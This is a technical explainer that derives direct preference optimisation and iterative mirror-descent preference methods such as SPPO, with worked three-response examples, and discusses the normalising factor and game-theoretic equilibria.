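# Iterative Preference Optimisation from Mirror Descent and Its Relation to Direct Preference Optimisation

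## Preference data, the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Developers use it on models that can already follow instructions, because people can often pick the better of two answers even when they could not write the ideal answer themselves. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. A later group of methods works in rounds. In each round, the model generates new responses, an annotator compares them, and an update rule from mirror descent, a convex optimisation technique, shifts probability towards the responses that win more often. The two approaches share most of their algebra, which is easier to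 learn from DPO.

### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. The annotator may be a person or another model, and may not always choose the same winner from the same two responses. The underlying quantity is therefore a preference probability, P(y ≻ y'), the chance that the annotator prefers y to y'.

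Most methods explain these probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a single number, its reward r(x,y), and lets only the difference between two rewards matter:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a probability of 1/2 of being preferred, and a reward gap of log 2 (about 0.69) gives odds of two to one in favour of the response with the higher reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the model as a local approximation, because real labels also reflect tired annotators, ambiguous instructions and disagreement about values.

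For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, which the model produces with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Let their rewards be 0, log 2 and log 4. Bradley-Terry then implies that B beats A with probability 2/3, C beats B with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 4/5.

### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, the obvious course is to train the policy to maximise it. But a reward learned from comparisons is only reliable for responses like those the annotators saw, and a policy that chases it freely can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons for adding a penalty on distance from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

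KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio of y, which measures how far training has moved the probability of that response. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and large when π favours responses that π_ref almost never produces.

The KL-regularised objective is then to choose the π that maximises

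J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The normalising factor Z(x), also called the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. Solving the definition for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Putting that into J and collecting terms leaves

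J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z(x).

With β = 1, the example works out as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −log 2 |
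| B | 1/4 | log 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | log 4 | 1 | 1/2 | log 2 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2. B has a higher reward than A, but its probability does not change because its factor, exp(log 2) = 2, equals Z. A response gains probability only if its factor exceeds Z, the average factor under the reference policy.

The optimal policy scores log 2, or 0.69, and the reference scores 0.52. Always answering C gives the highest reward, 1.39, but the KL penalty is also 1.39, so this policy scores 0, which is worse than the untrained reference. A lower β weakens the penalty and lets the optimal policy move further from the reference. At β = 1/2, the optimal probabilities become 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference.

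### From the solution to a loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible responses of a hundred tokens. The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids the sum. It fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then improves the policy by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy's parameters.

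Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route through the expression for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it cancels:

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π*(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x)]

In the example, the log-ratios of C and A differ by log 2 − (−log 2) = log 4, which is the difference between their rewards. Nothing of substance goes missing with Z. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, so comparisons could never have revealed that constant anyway. (A method that needs a target for one response on its own cannot cancel Z and has to estimate or approximate it.)

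Bradley-Terry needs only the difference. The probability of each observed verdict therefore becomes a function of the policy, and fitting the policy by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)} [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters. Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is β times the log-ratio. The weight is near one when r̂ is much higher for the loser, and near zero when it is much higher for the winner. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate into repeating a word. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

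### What the derivation takes for granted

The argument uses a scalar reward in both the objective and the Bradley-Terry model. It also uses a single, fixed reference policy. If a developer replaces π_ref with the partly trained model halfway through training, the second half solves a different problem, because the KL penalty then measures divergence from that model instead of the original reference.

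The remaining assumption is about the data, because the loss constrains the policy only on responses that appear in pairs. Suppose the annotators in the example only ever compare A with B, and B wins two thirds of the time. The loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, whatever the probability of C. Both the true optimum (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) meet this condition. In a neural network, the probability of C depends on how changes to the shared parameters affect it, and no preference label constrains it.

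*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a more extreme case, in which the reference policy never produces the third response and the first response is preferred to the second in every label. Policies that put most of their probability on the third response can still minimise the DPO loss, while the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective gives that response zero probability. This example relies on unanimous labels, which would need infinite rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can also fail with bounded rewards.

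Song and colleagues' result depends on coverage, the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take. Offline DPO needs a bound on this ratio for every possible policy π, whereas RLHF, which samples from the policy as it trains, needs a bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so RLHF can measure and limit it. DPO trains only on the stored pairs, and they show that its policy's KL divergence from the reference can be infinite. A language model gives nearly every string some positive probability, so the stronger condition may formally hold, but with a constant so large that the guarantee is of little use. The theorem assumes that preferences come from a reward, so it isolates the effect of coverage and does not address whether the Bradley-Terry model is right.

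### Where the responses come from

Thin coverage is one reason to collect new data during training. In offline training, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. They often come from a public dataset generated by another model, in which case even π_ref is only a substitute for the policy that generated the responses.

In round-by-round training, the current policy π_t starts round t by generating several responses to each prompt in a batch. An annotator, usually a model to save money, compares the responses, and training on these comparisons produces π_{t+1}. DPO run this way is called iterated DPO. Fully online training shortens the cycle so that the policy generates new responses for every update or every few updates, as in reinforcement learning.

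In the usual RLHF pipeline, as Song and colleagues describe it, the responses are new at each step, but they are scored by a reward model trained once on an offline dataset, so they receive no new human judgement.

Papers on these methods often report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 fixed instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which uses a logistic regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Asking a GPT-4 preview model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

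### Preferences that no reward can express

Preferences are intransitive when they run in a circle. Changing one number in the example of A, B and C makes them so. B still beats A two times in three, and C still beats B two times in three, but A now beats C two times in three. No reward can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C), which is impossible. Replacing σ with any other rule under which the higher reward wins more than half the time would not help.

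The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles and also constrains how strong each preference can be. Under the model, odds multiply, so if B beats A at two to one and C beats B at two to one, C must beat A at four to one, or 80% of the time. If C beat A only 70% of the time, there would be no cycle, but the model would still be wrong.

A single person can have circular preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons, say accuracy in one and brevity in the next. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, point to experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969 that found such inconsistency in human choices. How often it occurs in the data that train language models is a separate, empirical matter. But a circle does not require anyone to be inconsistent. Take three annotators, an example from Zeng and colleagues with the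 labels changed:

- one ranks C over B over A
- one ranks A over C over B
- one ranks B over A over C

Each ranking is transitive, but a randomly chosen annotator prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each with probability 2/3. This is called the Condorcet paradox in social choice theory.

A reward can still be fitted to such data, but the result depends on how often each pair is compared. If the three pairs appear equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same reward, and the KL-regularised optimum is simply the reference policy. If the pairs are sampled from the starting policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), comparisons involving A are more common, and the fitted reward puts B about 0.17 above A and A about 0.17 above C, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that, in general, a fitted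 reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. They propose learning P(y ≻ y') directly, with a model that takes both responses as input.

Maximising reward can also differ from maximising preference probability when Bradley-Terry holds. Under that model r(x,y) − r(x,y') is the log-odds of y beating y', so maximising reward means maximising average log-odds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 3.2 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.69 adds 0.8. Both changes raise the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, but the first adds four times as much to the reward objective. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents a general objective from Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that includes both goals. Applying it to the log-odds recovers DPO's optimum, and applying it to the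 probability itself gives a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

The policy most likely to win depends on its opponent. In the circular example, B is the best reply to A, C to B, and A to C. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example it is the even mixture of all three responses, which no reward fitted to the pairs would single out. The remaining problem is how to train a model towards such a policy using only its own responses and a record of which ones win, without assuming a reward behind the preferences.

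## How a mirror descent step turns win rates into a new policy

Suppose training has reached a policy π_t, and new responses will compete against responses from that same policy. The natural score for a response y is its win rate:

w_t(y) = Σ_{y'} π_t(y') P(y ≻ y')

Let the win rate w_t(y) be the probability that the annotator prefers y to a response sampled from π_t. The prompt x is fixed, so the formulas omit it. A candidate policy π then beats π_t with probability Σ_y π(y) w_t(y). This expression is linear in the probabilities π(y), and its derivative with respect to π(y) is w_t(y), so the win rates form a gradient that an optimiser can follow.

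Maximising the win rate against π_t would put all the probability on the best reply to π_t, and if preferences were circular, the policy would jump to a different response each round. A mirror descent step moves the policy only part of the way towards that best reply.

### A gradient step with a different measure of distance

If a function has gradient g at the current point z_t, ordinary gradient ascent picks the new point z that maximises

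η⟨g, z⟩ − ½‖z − z_t‖²

The first term rewards movement along the gradient, the second charges for distance, and the step size η sets the balance. *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent* (2013) credits Nemirovski and Yudin with the generalisation, which keeps this form but allows other measures of distance. The standard choice is a Bregman divergence. Take a strictly convex function Φ, draw its tangent at z_t, and measure how far Φ lies above the tangent at z:

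D_Φ(z, z_t) = Φ(z) − Φ(z_t) − ⟨∇Φ(z_t), z − z_t⟩

If Φ is half the squared length of z, this is half the squared distance, and the step is ordinary gradient ascent. If Φ is the negative entropy Σ z log z, and z is a list of probabilities, the divergence is KL(z ‖ z_t). (Papers say "descent" because optimisation texts minimise losses. Here the loss is the negative of the win rate.)

With KL as the divergence, the new policy maximises

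η Σ_y π(y) w_t(y) − KL(π ‖ π_t), subject to Σ_y π(y) = 1

To solve this, attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

η w_t(y) − log [π(y) / π_t(y)] − 1 − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π_t(y) exp(η w_t(y)) times a constant, exp(−1 − λ), which is the same for every response. The probabilities must add to one, which fixes the constant, so

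π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η w_t(y)) / Z_t, with Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η w_t(y))

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. The same KL-regularised objective is used to derive DPO, but here the reward is the win rate, the reference policy is π_t and β = 1/η. The derivation of the mirror descent step uses neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a fixed reward.

Taking logarithms gives the form that the training losses try to reproduce:

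log [π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] = η w_t(y) − log Z_t

In this form, the step adds η times the win rates to the log-probabilities under π_t, exponentiates, and divides by the sum. In Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014), this division is the projection back onto the set of probability distributions. As with rewards, adding a constant to every win rate does not change the new policy. A response with zero probability under π_t stays at zero.

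The update above is the multiplicative weights method, which Freund and Schapire (1996) gave in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* as a way to play a repeated game against an unknown opponent. The player keeps a weight on each action and, after each round, multiplies it by β^ℓ, where β is a number below one and ℓ is the loss the action would have suffered. Setting β = exp(−η) and ℓ = 1 − w_t(y) gives the update above. Freund and Schapire also developed a close relative called Hedge. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) presents multiplicative weights as mirror descent with negative entropy.

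In reinforcement learning, the corresponding procedure is soft policy iteration. It estimates how good each action is in each state under the current policy, then multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that estimate. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure is the same as KL mirror descent when a whole response counts as one action.

### One step with three responses

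From here on, the preferences among responses A, B and C are still circular but have unequal margins. A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The current policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A response ties with itself, so A's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.39 for B and 0.49 for C. With η = 1, the update is as follows.

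| Response | Current probability | Win rate | Current × exp(win rate) | New probability | Log-ratio | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.884 | 0.535 | +0.067 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.443 | 0.268 | −0.113 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 0.197 | −0.013 | 1/2 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.654. The logarithm of Z, 0.503, is the win rate a response must exceed to gain probability. This threshold is never below 1/2. It is close to 1/2 when η is small but can be much higher when η is large.

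The last column gives the Nash equilibrium for these preferences, where C has half the probability. This step moves A and C away from their equilibrium values, raising A's probability and lowering C's. The step depends only on win rates against the current opponents, and C wins slightly less than half the time against them because it loses to B more heavily than it beats A. C's win rate rises as B becomes rarer. If the same update is repeated, C's probability falls once more, to just under 0.197, and starts to rise in the third round.

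The choice of KL also matters. A step of the same size with squared distance would give (0.587, 0.207, 0.207), which would raise C's probability. That step compares each win rate with the plain average of the three, 0.483, and ignores how often the policy produces each response. For a language model, the plain average would run over every possible string, nearly all of them gibberish, whereas the KL step compares a response with those the model tends to write.

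KL also scales far better with the number of options. For n options and t steps, *Convex Optimization* gives an error of order √(log n / t), and log n is about 1,176 for the hundred-token responses counted earlier. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary gradient ascent on the probabilities does not have this logarithmic dependence on n.

### The preference game and its equilibrium

One step improves the policy's chances against its predecessor. To see where many steps lead, we can treat the comparison as a game. Two players each choose a policy, π and π', and the annotator compares one response from each. The first player receives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that its response wins, and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs add to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and the same annotator. Rock, paper, scissors, which Freund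 and Schapire use as an example, has the same structure if each player receives 1/2 for a tie.

The average of w_t(y) under π_t is P(π_t ≻ π_t), the probability that one response sampled from the policy beats another sampled from the same policy. This average is exactly 1/2 for any policy and any preferences, because the orders (y, y') and (y', y) are equally likely and the first response's chances of winning in the two orders add to one. A model's win rate against itself therefore can't measure progress, since training can't raise it.

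The Nash equilibrium π* is the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π') over all opponents π'. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference which player reveals its policy first. Since the players are interchangeable, the highest win rate either can guarantee is 1/2, so P(π* ≻ π') is at least 1/2 for every π'.

In the example, A, B and C must each have an even chance of winning against the equilibrium policy. For A to break even, its expected gain against B must equal its expected loss to C. A beats B by a margin of 0.3 and loses to C by 0.1, so C must be three times as likely as B. The same reasoning for B makes C one and a half times as likely as A, so the probabilities of A, B and C are (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). In a circle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets half because A beats B by the largest margin, even though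 C beats A by the smallest.

This makes the equilibrium less sensitive to small changes than the policy that maximises a fitted reward. Munos and colleagues consider three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one group has a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two have 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium is (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε), which changes smoothly with ε. The reward-maximising policy puts all its probability on the first response when ε is slightly positive and on the second when ε is slightly negative.

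The guarantee covers only how often responses win, not by how much they win or whether any of them is good. If one response beats every other 51% of the time, the equilibrium policy always produces that response. Because this version of the game has no penalty for moving away from the original reference policy, that response may be one the starting model almost never writes.

The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, define it in a form that amounts to

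gap(π) = 2 × [max_y P(y ≻ π) − 1/2]

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response from π. It is enough to check single responses, because a mixture cannot do better than its best component. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the example, A wins 57% of the time against the current policy, so the gap is 0.14. After the update, A wins about 56% of the time, and the gap is 0.12. The policy has become harder to exploit, even though A and C have both moved away from their equilibrium probabilities.

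### One policy on both sides

The classical way to solve such a game uses two learners that play against each other and update after every round. For language models, this means keeping two large models in memory and using a notoriously unstable kind of adversarial training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one learner is enough. Its method is Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which has almost the same name as the later SPPO of Wu and colleagues.

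Both learners start from the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, each response then has the same win rate for both learners, so they make the same update and have the same policy in the next round. By induction, their policies are the same in every round, so only one copy is needed.

The rest of the argument relies on regret, a standard quantity in online learning. After T rounds, the learner's regret is the difference between what the best single response would have won against the sequence of opponents and what the learner itself won:

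Reg(T) = max_y Σ_t w_t(y) − T/2

The term T/2 appears because the policy wins exactly half the time against itself. An algorithm is "no-regret" if Reg(T)/T tends to zero for any sequence of opponents.

Now let π̄_T be the average of the T policies. To sample from it, pick one of the T models at random and let that model write the whole response. The average of a response's win rates over the rounds, (1/T) Σ_t w_t(y), is its chance of beating π̄_T. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives the best response's advantage over π̄_T, and

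gap(π̄_T) = 2 Reg(T) / T

Swamy and colleagues state this as a bound for any no-regret algorithm, so mirror descent with KL is only one option. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) had already used a general result of this kind, with a single learner, for problems with the same antisymmetry. Swamy and colleagues brought the idea to preference learning and showed that for a language model the multiplicative weights version is the exponential update above. They score preferences from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so their η is half as large for the same step.

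The SPO experiments do not include language models. The test closest to the running example combined three populations, each with consistent preferences over three options, in proportions that made the overall preferences circular. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly across a range of proportions. A baseline that kept retraining a reward model on new comparisons typically put all its probability on one option.

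Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots. When a true reward determined every label, SPO matched or beat the reward-model baseline. When some labels were randomly flipped, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They attribute the gap to the reward model averaging out noise. The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by returning the single policy that scores best on validation data instead of the average policy.

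The theorem requires two players. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies alignment games with more than two players and reports that no-regret self-play has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium in them.

### How quickly the average policy improves

Multiplying together the updates from T rounds gives

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp(ηT · P(y ≻ π̄_T))

The policy after T rounds is therefore the KL-regularised best reply to the average of all earlier policies. The KL penalty is measured against the starting model, and its coefficient, 1/(ηT), shrinks as training continues. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play, an older method in which each player makes the exact best reply to the opponent's past average.

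The win rates change with the policy, so T steps of size η give a different policy from one step of size ηT. With a fixed reward, both would give the same policy, and there would be no need for rounds.

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the rate. With η of order 1/√T, the duality gap of π̄_T is of order 1/√T. Their proof applies a theorem from Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), with the current policy as the opponent in every round. A standard argument through the normalising factor reaches the same rate. Take the logarithmic form of the update and add it up over T rounds:

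log [π_{T+1}(y) / π_1(y)] = η Σ_t w_t(y) − Σ_t log Z_t

The left side is at most log [1/π_1(y)], because no probability exceeds one. On the right, Z_t is the average of exp(η w_t(y)) under π_t, and the win rates lie between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then says that log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging and dividing by ηT gives

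P(y ≻ π̄_T) ≤ 1/2 + η/8 + log [1/π_1(y)] / (ηT)

Let C be the largest value of log [1/π_1(y)] over all responses. Then the duality gap is at most η/4 + 2C/(ηT). The first term accounts for steps that overshoot, and the second for starting far from where the policy needs to go. The bound is smallest when η = √(8C/T), which makes the gap at most √(2C/T).

In the example, C = log 5, or about 1.6. The starting policy has a gap of 0.14, and the bound falls below that only after 165 rounds. The bound is a worst case, and the average may do much better.

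Wu and colleagues treat C as a large constant. For a language model producing the same hundred-token responses, it is at least 1,176, so reducing the bound to a gap of 0.1 would take at least 235,000 rounds, and they ran three. The bound is smaller if the opponents must stay near the starting model, because C can then be replaced by KL(π ‖ π_1), where π is the opponent. Guaranteeing that no opponent with a KL divergence of at most 10 wins more than 55% of the time would take 2,000 rounds. The theorem supports the direction of the method but gives almost no information about the result of a three-round run.

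*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) shows that optimistic mirror descent, which uses a forecast of the next gradient, converges at a faster rate of (log T)/T. Swamy and colleagues prove a rate of about 1/T for ordinary multiplicative weights when one option beats all the others by a clear margin. However, their bound also grows in proportion to the number of options, while the general bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so the faster rate gives no benefit for a language model.

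The 1/√T theorem also relies on assumptions that training does not meet. The network must be able to represent the exact update and reach it in every round, and the win rates must be exact, whereas a real run estimates them from a few sampled opponents. The theorem's other assumption, that the starting model gives every response in a finite set positive probability, holds for language models with a length limit.

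The guarantee also covers only the average policy. Developers would have to keep all T models to use that average, and Chen and colleagues object to the storage and computation this requires. In practice, developers keep the last model, which may circle the equilibrium or move away from it even while the average converges. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with proving that the last model can diverge.

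Even one exact step is infeasible for a real model, because the target for each log-ratio contains log Z_t, and Z_t is as hard to compute as the normalising factor in DPO's derivation.

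## The normalising factor and the ways of dealing with it

A training loss can take its targets straight from the logarithmic form of the update:

target log-ratio of y = η w_t(y) − log Z_t

The current policy generates responses, and training adjusts the network until each response's log-ratio is close to its target. Comparing y with a few other samples gives a rough estimate of w_t(y). The normalising factor is harder to compute because it is a sum over all responses, and each term contains a win rate that is itself an average over all responses. Computing it exactly for the hundred-token responses counted earlier would take about 10^1,020 comparisons per prompt.

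An error in log Z_t shifts the targets of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of the responses, but the probabilities implied by the targets no longer add to one, so no policy can match all the targets. Existing methods estimate log Z_t from samples, cancel it by comparing two responses to the same prompt, or replace it with a constant or the average reward.

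### The soft value

Dividing log Z_t by η puts it on the same scale as a win rate. The derivation of DPO showed that the maximum of the KL-regularised objective is β log Z. If the reward is the win rate against π_t and β = 1/η, the objective is a policy's win rate minus 1/η times its KL divergence from π_t, and its maximum is log Z_t/η. Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximum a soft value.

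As η grows, the penalty for moving away from the current policy shrinks, and the soft value rises from near the average win rate of 1/2 towards the win rate of the best response. In the running example, the best response is A, which wins 57% of the time.

| η | log Z | η/2 | Soft value, log Z/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.5 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5 | 0.525 |
| 1000 | 569.3 | 500 | 0.569 |

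The gap between the second and third columns has an exact meaning. Average both sides of the update over responses drawn from π_t. The win rates average 1/2, and the log-ratios average −KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), so

log Z_t = η/2 + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

The unknown part of log Z_t is therefore the distance that the exact update moves the policy. (This KL divergence averages over the old policy's responses, whereas the penalty in the mirror descent step averages over the new policy's.)

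Wu and colleagues also interpret the soft value as a baseline. Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning raise the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. If the samples come from the policy being trained, a baseline that is the same for all responses affects the gradient's noise but not its average. The squared loss on log-ratios has a gradient of this form, with log Z_t/η as the baseline.

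An error in log Z_t is harmless at the start of a round, when the policy being trained still equals π_t. Later in the round, the samples come from an older policy, so the error changes the policy that training produces.

### Estimating it from samples

The direct way to estimate Z_t is to sample responses and average exp(η w_t(y)) over them. Wu and colleagues describe a version that scores each response against K samples from π_t and uses B further samples for the average, which takes about KB comparisons per prompt. Its loss approaches the exact loss as K and B grow.

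An average of exponentials is hard to estimate when rare, high-scoring responses dominate it, as they can here. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the scores are rewards instead of win rates. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10^40 samples, because nearly all of Z comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean. No realistic sample would contain such responses.

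Win rates cannot exceed one, so the problem is milder here, but it returns when η is large. Wu and colleagues used η = 1000 in their experiments and drew five samples per prompt. Suppose the annotator ranks all responses in a strict order, which spreads the win rates of sampled responses evenly between 0 and 1. Estimating Z_t to within about 10% at that η would then take roughly 50,000 samples per prompt.

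A second network can also learn to predict log Z from the prompt. Matrenok and colleagues mention one such method, DRO, but object that training two networks together loses the simplicity that makes DPO-like methods attractive.

### Cancelling it with a second response

Subtracting the targets of two responses to the same prompt removes log Z_t, just as it removed Z(x) from DPO:

log [π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] − log [π_{t+1}(y') / π_t(y')] = η [w_t(y) − w_t(y')]

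At η = 10 in the example, A's log-ratio must exceed B's by 1.8 whatever Z is, because Z cancels in the difference. REBEL, online IPO and Direct Nash Optimization all build on this cancellation.

The equation is exact, but it does not determine the level of either log-ratio. If both fall by the same amount, the loss for that pair does not change, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Matrenok and colleagues argue that with limited data, pairwise training often lowers both probabilities and shifts probability towards responses that nobody has scored.

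Cancellation also works with more than two responses. One method replaces log Z_t by the average, over all sampled responses to a prompt, of η times the reward minus the current log-ratio. The remaining errors are deviations from this group mean, and the sum of their squares is proportional to the sum of squared differences over all pairs in the group. The method is therefore equivalent to cancelling log Z_t in every pair, although it looks like an estimate of log Z_t.

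### A constant in its place

Wu and colleagues' method, SPPO, replaces log Z_t with η/2, so only the win rate has to be estimated. The target becomes η(w_t(y) − 1/2), so a response should gain probability if it wins more than half the time and lose probability if it wins less than half.

Their Appendix A supports the choice by calculating log Z for K sampled responses in two extreme cases. In the "disordered" case, a fair coin flip decides which response in each pair always wins. Each response's win rate is then an average of K − 1 coin flips and a tie with itself. As K grows with η fixed, all the win rates approach 1/2 and log Z approaches η/2. Any other distribution of preference probabilities with a mean of 1/2 gives the same limit.

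The order of the limits matters because, for finite K, the expected value of Z exceeds exp(η/2) by a factor of about exp(η²/8K), provided K is much larger than η. At η = 1000, K would have to be well above 125,000 for that factor to be close to one. There is also nothing to learn in the limit, since responses that all win half the time give no reason to change the policy. More generally, the identity for log Z_t shows that log Z_t equals η/2 only when the exact update leaves the policy unchanged.

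In the "ordered" case, the annotator ranks all K responses and always prefers the higher-ranked one. The response in place i from the bottom beats the i − 1 responses below it and ties with itself, so its win rate is (i − 1/2)/K. As K grows, the average of the exponentials becomes an integral:

log Z → log ∫₀¹ exp(ηu) du = log [(e^η − 1)/η]

This is about 0.54 at η = 1, close to SPPO's constant of η/2, but 993 at η = 1000, nearly twice that constant. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because intransitive human preferences partly motivated their method, and they suggest tuning the constant as a hyperparameter. In their limitations section, they add that a constant helps reduce variance only when it is close to the soft value.

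Matrenok and colleagues turned the ordered case into a method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). They replace each reward by its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by construction, so Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1), the same formula with β = 1/η. The quantiles must still be estimated, so some sampling error remains, but they calculate that the targets are much less noisy than with an estimated Z.

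The comparison of QRPO with DPO covered a wide range of settings, with 225 models trained per method. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the best Llama 8B model trained with QRPO had a length-controlled win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, both methods scored 38.8%. QRPO estimated its quantiles from only three reference responses per prompt in these runs. Knowing Z therefore makes pointwise training workable, though with Mistral 7B it did no better than DPO, which cancels Z.

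### Targets that no policy can meet

In the running example with η = 10, SPPO's constant is wrong and gives target log-ratios of 0.7 for A, −1.1 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Response | Current probability | Implied by the constant | Best fit | Exact update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.007 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.141 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.288 | 1 | 1 |

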